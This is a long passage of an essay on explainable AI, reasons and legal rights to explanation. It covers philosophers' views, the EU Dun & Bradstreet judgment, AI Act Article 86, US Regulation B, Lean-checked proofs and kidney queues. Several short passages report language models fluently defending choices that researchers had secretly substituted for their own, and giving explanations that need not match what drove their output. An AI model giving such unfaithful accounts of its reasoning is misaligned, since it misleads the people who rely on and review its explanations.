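He accepts several limits to his account. His explanations only "purport to justify" an output, and to assess an explanation, a person has to know what makes a good parole decision or a good loan. When the network relies on a correlation that nobody can make sense of, people may know exactly which belief led to the output but have no idea whether it is a good reason. Engineers repairing a faulty system will also need a deeper account of how it works.

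The weak point in Zerilli's argument is how much it relies on prediction. He says that to call an action justified, we need to know that the factors in the explanation really influenced it. But he also says that an explanation citing race could be valuable even if the model used only age and criminal history, provided it predicted the scores accurately. These two claims conflict when features are correlated. An explanation that cites April's university might correctly predict nine rankings in ten even if the system uses only postcodes, and April's ranking could be one it gets wrong.

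A fairly simple remedy is to test the explanation on cases where the two features do not occur together. If candidates from the same university get different rankings when they live in different places, the university does not fully explain the rankings. Accurate predictions in those cases would be much better evidence of what the system relied on than accuracy on average.

### Living up to the reasons one gives

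The argument from parity assumes that people's stated reasons explain their decisions no better than post-hoc explanations explain a model's. Some evidence for this comes from an experiment by Petter Johansson and colleagues. Participants looked at two photographs and chose the more attractive face. The experimenter then secretly swapped the photographs, showed participants the face they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Most didn't notice the swap and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

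The philosopher Uwe Peters argues that this overlooks what people do after giving a reason. In follow-up studies, participants who chose between the same faces again tended to pick the one they had defended. In another study, researchers gave people false feedback about how they had rated a policy statement. Many then defended the opposite of their original view, and the change could last a week, especially among those who had given reasons for it.

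Peters explains this through what philosophers call mindshaping. When people state a reason, they both report what is in their minds and commit themselves to thinking and acting accordingly. Others criticise them if they break that commitment. If Herbert says he rejected April because she lacked experience and then hires someone with even less, his colleagues will call him inconsistent. To avoid this, he will try to make experience matter in his later decisions, even if it wasn't what made him reject April.

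Software that explains another model's outputs doesn't have this effect on the model. If it cites age when the model uses ethnicity, the mistake will remain until a person finds and corrects it. Peters worries that AI explanations worded like human reasons will attract the trust that people have learned to place in speakers who regulate themselves. He thinks the people affected should know that the AI lacks this self-regulation, though he recognises that telling them might lead them to reject advice from accurate systems.

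He doesn't claim that people are always easier to understand than machines. When he made the argument, he knew of no study comparing how well the two kinds of explanation predict later decisions.

The argument also offers less to April than to later candidates. If Herbert rejected her because of her race and sincerely blamed her lack of experience, he might judge the next Black applicant on experience, but his explanation of April's rejection would still be false. Applying a reason consistently also does not make it a good one, since a manager could hold himself to a bad reason for years. The experiments suggest that people can come to hold a view because they defended it by mistake.

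Still, Peters's account helps answer a question in *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence*, which asks why an explanation that a decision-maker gives us should be preferable to one we find for ourselves. Someone who studied the habits and norms of Herbert's department might well understand its decisions better than he does. But if Herbert gives the reason himself, both April and the next applicant can hold him to it.

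A company could try to get a similar effect from a machine by retraining its model whenever the rankings depart from the reasons given for them. Peters points out that this constraint could make the model less accurate, which would defeat the purpose of using a complex one. In hiring, the loss of accuracy might be acceptable, although the company, not the model, would be living up to the reasons.

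Explainable AI could still help to justify outputs. In a later paper, *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) argues that it can provide public justificatory reasons for the outputs of opaque systems. He points out that some uncertainty about conclusions is unavoidable even in science done entirely by people. The two positions seem compatible, because an explanation can give people considerations they can assess for themselves even if the model has made no commitment to act on them.

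### Causes without reasons

Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, rejects the whole approach taken by Zerilli and by Baum and colleagues. He sorts views on what it means to explain something by an agent's reasons into two groups, and argues that explanations of black-box models fit neither.

On causal or dispositional views, a motivating reason is a state that causes an agent to act or disposes the agent to do so. But not every cause of an action qualifies, because having a motivating reason involves a normative attitude, in which the agent takes something to count in favour of what they do. Graff finds it unclear how the internal states of a black-box model could provide such an attitude.

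If some of the hiring system's weights lower April's score because of her postcode, the postcode affects the output. A software fault can also affect the output, but nobody would call the fault the system's reason. To treat the postcode as a reason, the system would have to do more than respond to it. The undemanding definition that Baum and colleagues use avoids this problem, but it leaves little difference between a system's reasons and the information that caused its output.

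On interpretative views, a reason explanation shows a decision in a positive light from the decision-maker's own perspective. According to Graff, whoever gives the explanation must therefore be able to accurately answer further questions about why the decision-maker saw things that way. Such an explanation also assumes that the decision-maker has beliefs and concerns we can recognise.

Herbert meets these conditions. If someone asks him why it matters that April might leave early, he can say that recruiting a manager is expensive and takes up months of his time. LIME can produce more numbers about the hiring system, but they won't show why the system counts leaving early against a candidate.

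Zerilli could reply that the company's aims provide the answer, since the company built or bought the system to find managers who would stay. That is a reasonable way to make sense of the ranking, but the aims belong to the company, and its people are the ones who can say whether the ranking served those aims. And if the system marks April down for her race, explaining the ranking by the company's official aims will make it look better than it is.

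Graff concludes that XAI's outputs are better regarded as other types of explanation, such as causal ones, than as reasons. He warns that calling them reasons could give users false expectations and lead them to rely on the systems too much.

If he is right, much of Baum and colleagues' practical advice still applies. "The system lowered April's score because past employees with her qualifications left early" can be a purely causal statement, but Herbert can still check whether it is true and whether it is a good reason to reject her.

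He can't treat the system like a colleague. If an experienced colleague told him that people like April leave early, he might assume she had thought about why they left and would have mentioned it if the company had treated them badly. But the system may never have had any information about why they left. Someone who believes the system has reasons could easily make the same assumption about it, which is the kind of over-reliance that worries Graff.

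In his doctoral dissertation, *Decision-makers without Reasons*, Graff asks more broadly whether AI systems can respond properly to moral reasons at all. He is also concerned with how they influence people like Herbert. According to Utrecht University's *PhD defence Joris Graff*, he thinks algorithms should ideally help people decide for reasons they themselves endorse, but that many influence people without their noticing.

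### Do these objections apply to language models?

Suppose the company replaces its ranking system with a large language model. The model reads the applications and writes that April is an excellent candidate, but that people with her background tend to leave within a year. If Herbert asks why this matters, the model writes that replacing a manager is expensive and unsettles the staff. It can also answer if he asks why the staff matter.

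The model's answers appeal to concerns that anyone would recognise, so the interpretative objection can't be made in quite the same way. However, Graff requires the answers to be accurate, and they may not be, since Claude usually argued for the goals that Gurnee and colleagues had substituted for its own choices. It was much less ready to defend factual mistakes, but weighing the risk that April will leave is more like choosing between goals than getting a fact right.

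So the interpretative objection seems to apply to many of the explanations that language models now give, but it depends on how the models behave, and future models may behave differently. A classifier that produces only a score can't answer a question about its concerns.

The causal objection is harder to assess. Language models have internal states that represent something and affect what they write. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed Claude's features for pre-eclampsia, Claude suggested asking the patient a different question. Such a state is closer to a reason than a weight attached to a postcode is, but the experiment doesn't show that Claude took the patient's blood pressure to count in favour of its question.

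Whether anything could show this depends on what it is to take something as a reason. One possibility is that it consists entirely in certain dispositions, such as citing the consideration, weighing it against others, applying it in similar cases and dropping it when it turns out to be irrelevant. On this view, the company could test its language model:

- It could submit April's application under a different name, or create a white candidate with the same background, and see whether the model is still worried about people leaving.
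- It could tell the model that the people who left early had been on one-year contracts. The model should then give up the reason, and April should rise in the ranking unless there was something else against her.
- It could give the model an irrelevant objection and see whether the reason survives.

If the model did well in thousands of varied tests like these, someone who holds this view would have little ground for denying that it had reasons. Others think that a normative attitude requires more than dispositions, perhaps consciousness or a stake in the outcome, so the tests wouldn't persuade them. The tests would still be useful to Herbert, because they check whether the recommendation depends on the reason he has been given.

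It would also help to look inside the model. The philosopher David Chalmers has argued that researchers should describe AI systems in terms of their goals and their models of the world, which might show whether a system has the concerns it writes about. But *Explaining neural networks with reasons* (Hornischer and Leitgeb, 2025) quotes his admission that no broad and reliable techniques for this exist yet.

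### Building reasons into a system

Hornischer and Leitgeb present their work as a first step. They use a mathematical theory of reasons to calculate a "reasons vector" for each neuron in a network. They can then use the vector to work out how strongly the neuron supports a given proposition, such as that a picture shows the digit 2 or that a text expresses a negative opinion. A single neuron can support several propositions to different degrees. They report that intervening on a neuron changes the network's output in the way expected from the neuron's vector.

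A reason in this sense is a piece of evidence inside the network. It is closer to a reason for believing something than to a reason for doing something, and it may be a bad one. If the network had only seen wolves in snow, a neuron that responds to snow could count as strong evidence for "wolf". In a hiring system, the method might reveal that a neuron that responds to certain postcodes counts as evidence for "unsuitable". That would be very useful to Herbert because it would give him a reason to distrust the ranking.

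Two other projects are about reasons for acting. In July 2025, Lisa Dargasz published a study of "reason-based artificial moral agents", which extend reinforcement learning. These agents learn to maximise a reward, and they also use feedback on particular cases to learn rules that connect morally relevant facts to obligations. They then pursue their tasks in ways that respect those obligations.

Suppose a delivery robot passes someone who has fallen into a river. If it has learned that a person in danger is a reason to help, and that this reason outweighs delivering on time, it will stop. Its explanation would cite the danger, which would be what actually made it stop. Dargasz built a first version, and initial experiments show that the idea can work on a small scale, but not that it would work on a street.

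A "reason" here is a normative one, something that counts in favour of helping. But the agent learns what counts from whoever gives the feedback, so if that person has poor judgement, the agent will reliably act on poor reasons. XPLAIN's medical knowledge had the same limitation, although its developers wrote that knowledge down themselves, while Dargasz's agents have to infer their rules from cases.

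GRACE, which Felix Jahn and colleagues presented in January 2026, puts the moral reasoning in a separate part of the system. Kevin Baum, who co-wrote the paper about Herbert and April, is one of the team. GRACE has three parts:

1. A moral module uses explicit reasons and rules of logic to work out which general courses of action are permissible.
2. A decision-making module, which can contain an AI agent of almost any design, chooses the most effective way to carry out a permissible course of action.
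3. A guard monitors the agent and enforces the moral module's conclusions.

Jahn and colleagues demonstrated the design on a therapy assistant built from a language model. The demonstration, which was not a trial with patients, is meant to show how people could understand, challenge and improve the reasons that constrain the assistant.

Here too, "reason" means a normative reason, or at least what the people who supply the reasons take to be one. Because the reasons are explicit, someone who thinks one is mistaken can ask for it to be changed. The guard also makes the assistant's actions depend on these reasons, so they are more than a post-hoc explanation. This avoids much of the dispute between Graff and his opponents, because nobody has to determine whether the language model itself has reasons.

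But the reasons in the moral module explain only what the agent may do, not why it chose one permissible option over another. In a hiring system, such a module could forbid ranking anyone by race or a proxy for it, and a guard could block rankings that broke the rule. If April's ranking passed, Herbert would have some reason to think it wasn't discriminatory, but he still wouldn't know why the system had left her out of the top three.

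## A refused phone contract and the legal right to an explanation

Herbert wanted to know why the hiring system had passed April over, and April may be entitled to know too. The leading European case on what companies must tell people in her position is about a refused mobile phone contract that would have cost €10 a month.

An Austrian phone operator refused a contract to a woman whom the court papers call CK. It relied on an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B). CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". That phrase comes from Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Companies must give people this information when a computer alone makes a decision that significantly affects them.

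In a 2023 case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to deal with someone, according to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, from the law firm Arthur Cox. D&B therefore could not object that it only supplied a score and that the operator made the decision.

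### The score D&B explained and the score behind the refusal

D&B went to court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling CK anything more. It had already sent her a score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that this information didn't let her understand how D&B had arrived at the score. Even if the statement about weighting was true, she couldn't tell from it which facts had counted against her.

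CK had won, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, declined to do so. It considered that D&B had done enough, although D&B had told her nothing new since the ruling. CK then took the city to the Vienna Administrative Court, which asked an expert what D&B would have to disclose. The expert listed:

- the personal data D&B had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
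- the mathematical formula
- the value D&B had assigned to her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value, such as an age band

The expert also wanted D&B to hand over the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's score, so that she could check D&B's account against other cases.

The information D&B had sent CK showed that her credit was very good, yet the assessment behind the refusal had rated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The Vienna court saw clear signs that D&B's information was false. It asked the Court of Justice how much D&B had to disclose, whether CK had to be able to verify it, and how to handle trade secrets.

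### What the Court required

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated decision works and of its result. Different language versions of the GDPR translate the word "meaningful" as useful, relevant or important. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so the information people receive must be both intelligible and useful.

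The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and easily accessible form. The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation must be faithful to the process used, which D&B's letter was not. The Court held that D&B must explain how it reached the rating behind the refusal, including why that rating differed from the score it had sent her.

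The Court ruled that sending CK a complex mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company can't use the complexity of its system as an excuse. CK must at least be able to understand which of her personal data D&B used, and how.

The Court also said that the Vienna court could find the duty met if D&B told CK to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, like the ones for the refused loan, so a company could again choose to describe an innocuous change.

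If D&B thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or someone else's personal data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much CK may see. Austrian law had generally denied people access when access would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a general rule, because the authority or court must weigh the interests in each case.

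This arrangement may also help with faithfulness, because a court that has the formula and CK's data can recalculate the score. CK would find it very hard to verify D&B's account herself without the formula, and the Court did not hold that she must be able to do so.

### A cause she can contest

According to the Court, the main purpose of the explanation is to help people use their rights under Article 22(3) of the GDPR to have a human look at the decision, to give their own point of view, and to contest the outcome. So CK is entitled to a causal explanation because she may want to contest the decision.

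She isn't entitled to a justification. Suppose D&B told her that she would have passed if she had lived in another district. She would know what had lowered her score, and she could object that her address is weak evidence of whether she can afford €10 a month. But the judgment doesn't oblige D&B to answer with records showing that people in her district often fail to pay. Article 22(3) lets her put the objection to a person, but it doesn't specify what kind of answer would be good enough.

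The GDPR comes closest to requiring such records in recital 71 of its preamble, which states that companies should use appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures for profiling. But this concerns the quality of the method, and a sound method can still give the wrong result for CK.

All three types of explanation could help satisfy the judgment, but none is sure to. An intrinsically explainable model makes it easier to give an accurate explanation, but the company still has to describe how the model works in words the person understands. A post-hoc explanation is acceptable if it is accurate about the model, as a counterfactual can be. A human-centred story has the form the Court wants, but it would fail if the reasons in it were a language model's guesses.

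The judgment left the Vienna court to decide what D&B must tell CK. The GDPR itself may change, because the European Commission has proposed amending it as part of a wider package on digital rules. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) notes that the Parliament and the Council were still negotiating those amendments after the rest of the package's AI provisions had become law. Until they agree, companies have to follow the GDPR as the Court interpreted it.

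### Article 86 and decisions that people make with AI

Herbert's case differs from CK's because he makes the final decision himself. If he considers the system's ranking rather than merely signing it off, the GDPR's rules on purely automated decisions may not apply. The EU's AI Act fills part of this gap. Under the European Commission's *Article 86* text, people can ask for an explanation when an organisation makes a decision about them "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk AI systems, including those used in hiring and in assessing creditworthiness. The decision must affect them significantly, in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so someone in CK's position would normally rely on the GDPR.

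The organisation has to give "clear and meaningful explanations" of both the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

Herbert could explain the first without any XAI method. He could tell April that the system had ranked all the applicants, that he had read the top ten applications, and that he had followed its recommendation of three other people.

It's less clear what the "main elements" of a decision are. They might be the facts that affected it most, in which case Article 86 requires a causal explanation, or they might include the organisation's reasons for it. Under the second reading, the article comes closer to requiring a justification than the GDPR does, but Herbert could still comply by truthfully giving a bad reason. The article also provides no way to contest the decision, so April would have to challenge it under another law, such as discrimination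 law, using what she learned.

The type of explanation she needs depends on how Herbert made his decision. If he had his own reasons, he can state them in plain words. If he simply followed the ranking, the main elements of his decision are whatever determined the ranking, and he needs a readable model or a faithful post-hoc explanation to identify them.

Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, but many of the Act's rules for high-risk systems start later. Just before that date, the EU passed the AI Omnibus, which postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for hiring, credit and similar systems (Council of the European Union, 2026). Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the Omnibus doesn't change its date. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026.

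So Article 86, as worded, already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. An employer could argue that no hiring system is legally high-risk until December 2027, so April has no right to an explanation under Article 86. The text doesn't settle the point, and it would be risky for her to count on the right before then.

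Even after that date, many older systems may remain exempt. Under the Omnibus, the Act will apply to high-risk systems already in use when the postponed rules start only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their systems don't change. A private employer that keeps an old hiring system unchanged might never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86.

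### Principal reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit for decades. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses an applicant to give her the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can request them. Under the regulation, citing internal policies or a failure to reach the qualifying score isn't enough. The Austrian operator's reason for refusing CK, that she wasn't creditworthy enough, would probably not have met this standard.

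The official commentary on Regulation B requires these reasons to be causes of the refusal, in that they must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. But the lender may write "length of residence" without saying how or why it counted against the applicant. It must also disclose a factor such as the age of a car even if the applicant can't see what the car has to do with repaying a loan. An explanation can therefore comply fully without giving the applicant any idea whether the refusal was justified.

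The commentary describes two acceptable ways of picking the principal reasons from a scoring system. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of people who just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. These can give different answers, as an invented example shows:

| | Points for income | Points for debt |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 40 | 30 |
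| Average of those who just passed | 50 | 45 |
| Average of all applicants | 65 | 50 |

Compared with applicants who barely passed, she is 10 points short on income and 15 on debt, so debt comes first. Compared with all applicants, she is 25 points short on income and 20 on debt, so income comes first. The commentary allows either comparison. Choosing a reference for SHAP poses the same difficulty.

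The points make the calculation easy, but with an opaque model, a lender may be unable to tell which factors mattered. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which administers Regulation B, issued a circular on this problem. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Circular 2022-03* (2022) explains that lenders had to give the precise reasons for a refusal even if their models were too complex for them to identify those reasons. In effect, the Bureau told lenders not to use models they couldn't explain. It added in a footnote that post-hoc methods only approximate a model, and that a lender must be able to check whether the approximation is accurate.

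In a second circular, the CFPB (2023) said a lender could not pick the closest match from the checklist of common reasons on the Bureau's sample forms if the actual reason for the model's refusal wasn't listed.

The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The withdrawal removed the Bureau's interpretation but left the rule in place. Lenders still have to give specific and accurate principal reasons, and Regulation B contains no exception for opaque models. But lenders no longer have a clear warning from the regulator about how it would apply the rule to such models, and some may now take more risks with unreliable explanations.

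Regulation B changed again in 2026. The law firm Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) lists three main changes, in force since 21 July, none of them to the duty to give reasons. One change, which bears on justification, removes the provisions on disparate impact, where a neutral-looking practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage. Under those provisions, a lender could defend such a practice by showing that it met a legitimate business need that less harmful means couldn't serve as well. The lender therefore needed a normative reason for its whole practice, instead of for a single refusal.

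The three duties compare as follows:

| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 | Regulation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Causal explanation** | Yes, of the procedure actually applied | Probably, as part of the "main elements" | Yes, the principal reasons |
| **Route to contest** | Yes, through Article 22(3) | Not in the article itself | Not in the notice itself, though it may reveal an error |
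| **Justification** | No | Not expressly | No |
| **What could satisfy it** | A faithful account in plain words, including a counterfactual | The organisation's own account, with a faithful explanation of the output if it simply followed the system | A few factors read from the model, or accurate post-hoc attributions |

### What the law wants reasons for

None of these rules requires a justification, yet people often expect one when the law promises them reasons. In *Lost in Translation* (2024), Hofit Wasserman-Rozen, Ran Gilad-Bachrach and Niva Elkin-Koren sort the purposes of giving reasons in law by whom they serve.

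Giving reasons to the person affected is part of due process, and it treats her as an agent who can understand a decision and respond to it. Having to give reasons also leads to better decisions. A judge who tries to write down why one side should win may find that the argument doesn't work and change her mind. Finally, reasons strengthen the legal system's authority by making officials accountable, helping people see decisions as legitimate, and guiding others who want to know how similar cases will go.

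Wasserman-Rozen and colleagues conclude that XAI serves neither the person affected nor the decision-maker, but is extremely well suited to strengthening the system's authority. They consider this combination dangerous because an explanation could make a system look legitimate without helping the people it is meant to protect.

They seem right about the decision-maker in the individual case. SHAP runs after the model has produced its score, and the attributions don't change that score. But a person who has yet to act on the score can still reconsider, and developers can use explanations to improve the next version of a model, as the examples of classifiers that relied on snow or on marks in X-rays show.

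The conclusion about the person affected also seems too harsh. If a counterfactual reveals a wrong debt figure, the applicant has something to contest, which is a large part of due process. But giving her a counterfactual does much less to acknowledge her as someone who is owed a reason.

CK's case illustrates their worry about authority, although no XAI tool was involved. CK learned nothing useful from "equal weighting", which may not even have described the assessment that led to the refusal. But the City of Vienna treated it as fulfilling D&B's duty.

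### Can the institution give the reasons that a model cannot?

The philosopher Elanor Taylor takes the objection further in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* (2023). She argues that the moral reasons for wanting such a right require something that is difficult, and perhaps impossible, to get from automated systems.

CK's case can illustrate the argument. People defend a right to explanation because an explanation would, for example, let her see whether D&B had treated her fairly, or treat her as someone to whom others must answer. To do that, it has to include considerations that could count for or against refusing her. An opaque model can provide a record of its calculations, or an estimate of how much her address affected the score, but neither explains why her address should matter. The right would then entitle her to something that doesn't serve its purpose. Taylor recommends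 evaluating automated decisions by their outcomes instead.

The argument is strong for some grounds and weak for others. CK needs only a causal explanation to find out whether D&B had the wrong date of birth for her. Kate Vredenburgh, another philosopher, defends the right as a protection for "informed self-advocacy", people's ability to represent their own interests to the institutions that make decisions about them. This includes knowing which facts to correct or change, and counterfactuals can help with that. It also includes arguing that a rule is unfair, for which CK needs to know the rule's intended purpose.

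The best reply to Taylor is that the duty to CK falls on an institution, not on the model, and institutions can give reasons of their own. The operator's managers could tell her that they refuse everyone D&B rates below a certain level because a large share of such customers stop paying. They could support this with their records and explain why the losses are serious enough to turn people away over €10 a month. None of this requires the network to have reasons, so Graff's objections to treating its outputs as reasoned don't apply.

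This reply shows that an institution can offer a justification even when its model is opaque, but the reason it gives has to be the one it acted on. If the managers had adopted the cut-off without looking at any records, and looked for supporting figures only after CK complained, those figures would not have been their reason, just as the missed payments were not the prejudiced loan officer's reason.

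The operator's reason is also general. It explains why a low rating is a ground for refusal, but not why CK deserved one. If she replies that she has never missed a bill, the managers can't tell whether D&B took that into account. They need a causal explanation of the score to know whether their general reason applies to her, so explanations of the model are still necessary even when the institution can give reasons. Some philosophers would nevertheless replace the right to an explanation with a right to a justification.

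European law makes the reply harder to put into practice when one company produces the score and another acts on it. CK pursued D&B, which could describe how it had rated her, but only the operator could say why it wouldn't trust someone with that rating to pay €10 a month. Article 86 of the AI Act puts the duty to explain on the organisation that both uses the system and makes the decision. That covers Herbert's company, but the article's wording doesn't clearly cover an operator that buys a score from someone else.

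## Machine-written proofs and organ queues: justification without explanation

Even a true account of how D&B scored CK would not have shown that the score was right. Conversely, people can confirm that some outputs are right without knowing anything about how the system produced them.

Suppose a woman asks a language model for two factors of 8,051, and it answers 83 and 97. The model may have used the fact that 8,051 is 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). Or it may have tried one number after another, reproduced the answer from its training data, or guessed. She doesn't need to know how it got the answer, because she can multiply 83 by 97 and get 8,051.

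Multiplying 83 by 97 justifies only the claim about their product. If she wants to know whether they are prime, she has to do a few divisions as well. Similarly, a school can easily confirm that a computer's timetable never puts a teacher in two rooms at once, but this doesn't show that there is no better timetable.

### What a Lean check leaves to mathematicians

A mathematical proof can also justify a claim, regardless of who or what wrote it. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*). Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

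An author states a theorem and writes its proof in Lean's formal language. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows, by fixed rules, from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results. If the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem follows from those axioms, unless the kernel has a bug. When a model writes the proof, nobody has to trust the model or know how it found the proof.

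The kernel can't tell whether the formal statement says what the manuscript claims. Suppose a manuscript claims that 8,051 is not prime, and the formal version is

there are whole numbers a and b such that a × b = 8,051

Lean would accept a proof that used a = 1 and b = 8,051. But every whole number, including the primes, has factors like these, so the statement should also have required both factors to be greater than 1.

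The mistake is easy to spot here, but a research result may depend on a long chain of definitions, and a slip in any of them could make the theorem much easier than the one stated in the manuscript. Readers can also be misled by Lean's conventions. Its main mathematical library defines any number divided by zero as zero, so a formula that a mathematician would call meaningless can be true in Lean.

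Mathematicians therefore have to read the statement and its definitions, though these are usually much shorter than the proof. They should also use Lean to list the axioms the proof depends on, in case the author has assumed something close to the conclusion. Lean doesn't check whether the result is new or whether it matters, so mathematicians have to judge that themselves. They may also find that a correct proof gives them little idea of why the theorem is true. They would then need an explanation of the mathematics, which learning how the model works would not provide.

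OpenAI says the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. Mathematicians can still check the arguments in those manuscripts by reading them, as they would check a colleague's. Until someone does, such a manuscript is much weaker evidence than a Lean proof, because a single bad step can invalidate the argument. If a proof has 300 steps and each has an independent 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that they all are is 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74%. Mathematicians can often repair a bad step once they find it.

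Even if the manuscripts with Lean proofs are correct, it doesn't follow that the rest probably are too, because the two groups may differ. A result may lack a Lean proof because nobody has got round to writing one, or because the argument has a gap that nobody could fill.

### Tom's place in the kidney queue

Hospitals have no equivalent of multiplication or Lean for checking who should get a kidney. Babic and colleagues imagine a patient, Tom, who demands to know why an automated system has put him fairly low in the transplant queue.

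They think an attribution from LIME or SHAP would fail him, because the procedure that generates it doesn't reliably track anything of moral importance.

Instead, they would give Tom a moral argument for his place in the queue, based on how badly he needs a kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed, whether he could cope with major surgery, and how many years of good-quality life he would gain compared with other patients. The argument might also include absolute limits, such as a rule that race and religion must never count. On their account, a system is justifiable if people can give an acceptable ethical justification for how its use distributes expected benefits and harms. If the system is also reliable, people can trust it without understanding it, much as they trust paracetamol because of clinical trials and regulators, although nobody fully understands how the drug relieves pain.

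Some queues would be very hard to justify. In their example, 50 of 100 patients are white, in their fifties and in poor health, and the other 50 are Black, in their twenties and in good health. The system gives the white patients the first 50 places, and Tom, who is Black, comes 57th.

A defender might say that patients in poor health need kidneys more urgently. This reason is relevant, since need is one of the considerations that Babic and colleagues accept. But the hospital would still have to explain why need outweighed the younger patients' better prospects in all 2,500 pairs of a white patient and a Black patient.

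Babic and colleagues consider a different defence, that the hospital drew the places by lot. They suggest that a lottery could be fair for scarce vaccines in an emergency but seems wrong for organs in ordinary circumstances.

The lottery defence has another problem. If a hospital drew the places at random, the chance of all 50 white patients coming first would be about 1 in 10²⁹. Anyone who saw this queue should conclude that no fair lottery produced it, so appealing to one can't justify the order.

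So a justification can depend on how the system produced its output. The rule that race must never count is another example, since whether race counted is a fact about the procedure. The hospital can investigate this without understanding the whole model, for instance by changing the race in Tom's record and running the system again, although this could miss a feature that stands in for race. Babic and colleagues allow justifications based on the process as well as on outcomes, so their claim that explanation is unnecessary seems too strong. A hospital needs at least a partial causal explanation for some justifications.

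Their own example of a flu outbreak suggests the same conclusion. A hospital decides to treat the sickest patients first, then finds that it refuses Black patients four times as often as white ones. If the white patients are sicker, the policy may still be justified, but if staff find it harder to recognise how sick the Black patients are, the hospital is failing to follow its own policy. The hospital can't tell from the moral principle alone which is true.

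### Appeal judges and their colleagues' motives

Babic and colleagues compare reviewing an AI system's output to hearing an appeal. American federal appeal judges usually accept the facts as the trial court found them and look for legal errors. They assess the reasons in the trial judge's written opinion and uphold the decision if those reasons are sound. They don't try to work out whether she was actually influenced by something else, for example a tendency to favour the police because she used to be a prosecutor.

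The comparison shows that people already accept justifications without knowing what caused a decision, even when someone's liberty is at stake. However, Babic and colleagues grant that evidence that the judge had taken a bribe would be relevant. The same should apply to evidence that a system had penalised Tom for his race.

But a trial judge writes her opinion before the appeal, which commits her to reasons the appeal court can review, whereas the organ system produces only the number 57. Someone at the hospital has to write the equivalent of the opinion and be willing to move Tom up if the reasons don't hold.

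Babic and colleagues don't think every output needs such an opinion. Writing one for each trade an algorithm makes on a stock exchange would be pointless. They think the case is strongest for sensitive decisions about scarce resources, and that people affected by less serious decisions might get a justification only if they apply for one. Their grounds resemble the legal purposes of giving reasons, such as accountability and respect for the person affected.

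### Justifiable AI and a patient's values

Babic and colleagues are sceptical about automating justifications. They argue that machines are good at finding facts, but that facts don't determine which ethical principle should take priority. Training a machine on majority opinion wouldn't solve the problem, because slavery was wrong however many people supported it.

Justifiable AI is a hypothetical medical system, proposed to help a doctor and patient choose a treatment together. One model, which may be opaque, would recommend a treatment. A second model would then write an argument that the treatment is right for this patient, based on the medical evidence and an explicit account of the patient's values. The argument need not describe how the first model reached its recommendation.

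Its defenders illustrate it with a man who has late-stage cancer. Chemotherapy might give him a few more years, but with mouth ulcers and little appetite, and he sees little point in living if he can't enjoy food with his community. The first model recommends palliative care, partly because of his ethnic group, which is correlated with preferences like his. If he received a faithful explanation, he would learn that his ethnicity had counted and might reject good advice as discrimination. The second model's argument would instead be based on the importance he places on enjoying food.

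He is the best person to check that part of the argument. If the system has assumed he holds the values typical of his ethnic group, but he doesn't much care about food, he can say so, which weakens the case for palliative care. His doctor can check the medical claims. If they accept the argument, *their decision* is based on the reason it gives, even though the first model's output was not.

The main danger is that the second model will argue for whatever the first recommends. Defenders reply that an argument for the wrong treatment is likely to contain a false claim or a bad inference, which the doctor may notice. This seems optimistic, because an argument can be entirely true and still mislead by leaving things out, and language models have argued fluently for choices that researchers had substituted for the models' own. It would be safer to have the second model make the best case for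 each treatment, so that the doctor and patient could compare them.

### Relying on a tested record

The hospital might instead point to the system's track record. Reliabilism, a theory in the philosophy of knowledge, holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that reliably leads to true beliefs. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (Smart, James and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two birdwatchers who both correctly identify a pink-spotted flycatcher. The expert's belief is justified even though she couldn't say precisely how she recognised the bird, while the novice's is not, because he is guessing. The paper suggests that people who use machine learning are usually reliabilists about it, whether they realise it or not.

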